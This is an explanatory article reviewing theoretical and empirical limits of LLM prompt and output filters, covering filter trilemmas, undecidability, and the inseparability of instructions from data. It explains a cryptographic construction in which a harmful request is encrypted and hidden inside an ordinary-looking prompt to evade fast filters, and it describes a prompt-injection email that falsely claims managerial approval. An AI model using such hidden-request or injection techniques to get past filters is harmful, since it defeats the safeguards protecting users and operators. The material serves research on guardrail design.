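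Bhatt and colleagues also prove a result for finite sets that doesn't rely on continuity. Suppose a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s. Since s itself passes through unchanged, the model receives s in both cases. A complete filter must therefore lose information, and any system for detecting attacks has to examine prompts before the filter changes them. This result is true but much weaker than the trilemma, because replacing harmful requests with harmless ones is the filter's purpose.

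### The experiments

Bhatt and colleagues tested the theorem about persistent unsafe regions on maps like those of Munshi and colleagues, with new data for GPT-5-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The three main runs used a filter that changes nothing, so ℓ is 0 and the theorem predicts that every cell above the threshold stays above it. The predictions necessarily matched for all unsafe cells (7, 7 and 66 in the three runs), because the filter left the inputs unchanged.

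Another run used a filter that does move prompts. The map had 82 filled cells, 66 of them unsafe. The filter shifted each cell almost perpendicular (89.5°) to the direction in which a smoothed version of the score fell fastest. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and all 3 did, along with 65 others. This is weak support, because a filter that moves prompts in that direction is unlikely to lower their scores. The filter also moved all 82 cells, including the 16 that weren't unsafe, but the theorem applies only to filters that leave safe prompts unchanged.

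They also tried filters that jump to a safer cell within a limited distance:

| Furthest jump, in cells | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 or 12 | 0 |

These filters aren't continuous, so the last row doesn't contradict the theorem. It shows that a discontinuous filter can avoid the theorem's limits, at least on the map. All the filters in these tests move points on a map instead of rewriting prompts, so the results don't show how a model would respond to rewritten text.

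The map gives little evidence of a continuous boundary. Among the boundary cells, the score nearest the threshold was 0.375 away from it. The steepest measured slope was 23.6, so if each axis runs from 0 to 1, the score at that point changes by about 0.95 between neighboring cells, almost its full range.

For Llama-3-8B, the paper estimates that the condition for a persistent unsafe region holds for a hypothetical filter that sends each prompt to the nearest safe one. That filter leaves no prompt unsafe by definition, so the estimate can't be right.

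### Limits on filters that can reject

Other theorems don't need continuity, so a sharp decision doesn't escape them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that some models have no effective prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. Their construction works like this:

1. An attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that normally takes a long calculation to find.
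2. The attacker generates an ordinary-looking prompt, using the encrypted request in place of the random numbers that would normally determine its words.
3. The model recovers those numbers from the words, does the long calculation, decrypts the request and follows it.

The calculation squares a number many times and keeps only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which leaves a remainder of 16 when n is 77. An attacker who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 1,024 with 4 and get 16 immediately. With large enough primes and enough squarings, a fast filter has no such shortcut and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

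Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof are contrived. They also prove that output filters can fail when an output's harmfulness is hard to compute, and that filters that rewrite prompts can fail if a hidden signal survives the rewriting.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a practical counterpart in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. When they let filters make more queries, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then leveled off above zero. They measured harm by keywords, and some of their filters also relied on keywords, so the plateau may reflect crude tools more than a fundamental limit.

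Unlimited computing time wouldn't always help either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that could output any text of any length, a perfect output filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the rules. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever delete a file, so no filter can perfectly enforce a ban on programs that delete files by reading them.

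If outputs have a maximum length, the set of forbidden outputs is finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though it may be impractical to find or run. Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. A monitor that watches the program run and stops it just before it deletes a file can perfectly enforce a ban on deleting files, because it only has to recognize that action.

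Some limits come from missing information. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, studied whether a model can tell a developer's instructions from untrusted text. With equal amounts of each, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how different the two sets of activations are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. A TV of 0.98 gives a minimum error of 1%. The same word has the same initial embedding in both kinds of text, so the initial embeddings must overlap to some extent. For deeper activations, the theorem assumes an overlap but doesn't prove one. The theorem doesn't apply to designs that process the two kinds of text separately.

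*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a refund and says the department head has approved it. The text alone doesn't show whether the claim is true. A fixed rule that ignores such claims blocks legitimate refunds, and one that accepts them lets attackers through. A blog post, *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), presents this argument and the trilemma as two formal proofs that prompt injection can't be fully solved. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call their argument informal, and the trilemma doesn't cover filters that reject prompts.

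Some of the usefulness a model loses to a defense may be recoverable. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that models often resist injected instructions by ignoring the surrounding text, even when the task requires them to process it. Further training restored much of their ability to process that text without making them more likely to follow the injected instructions.
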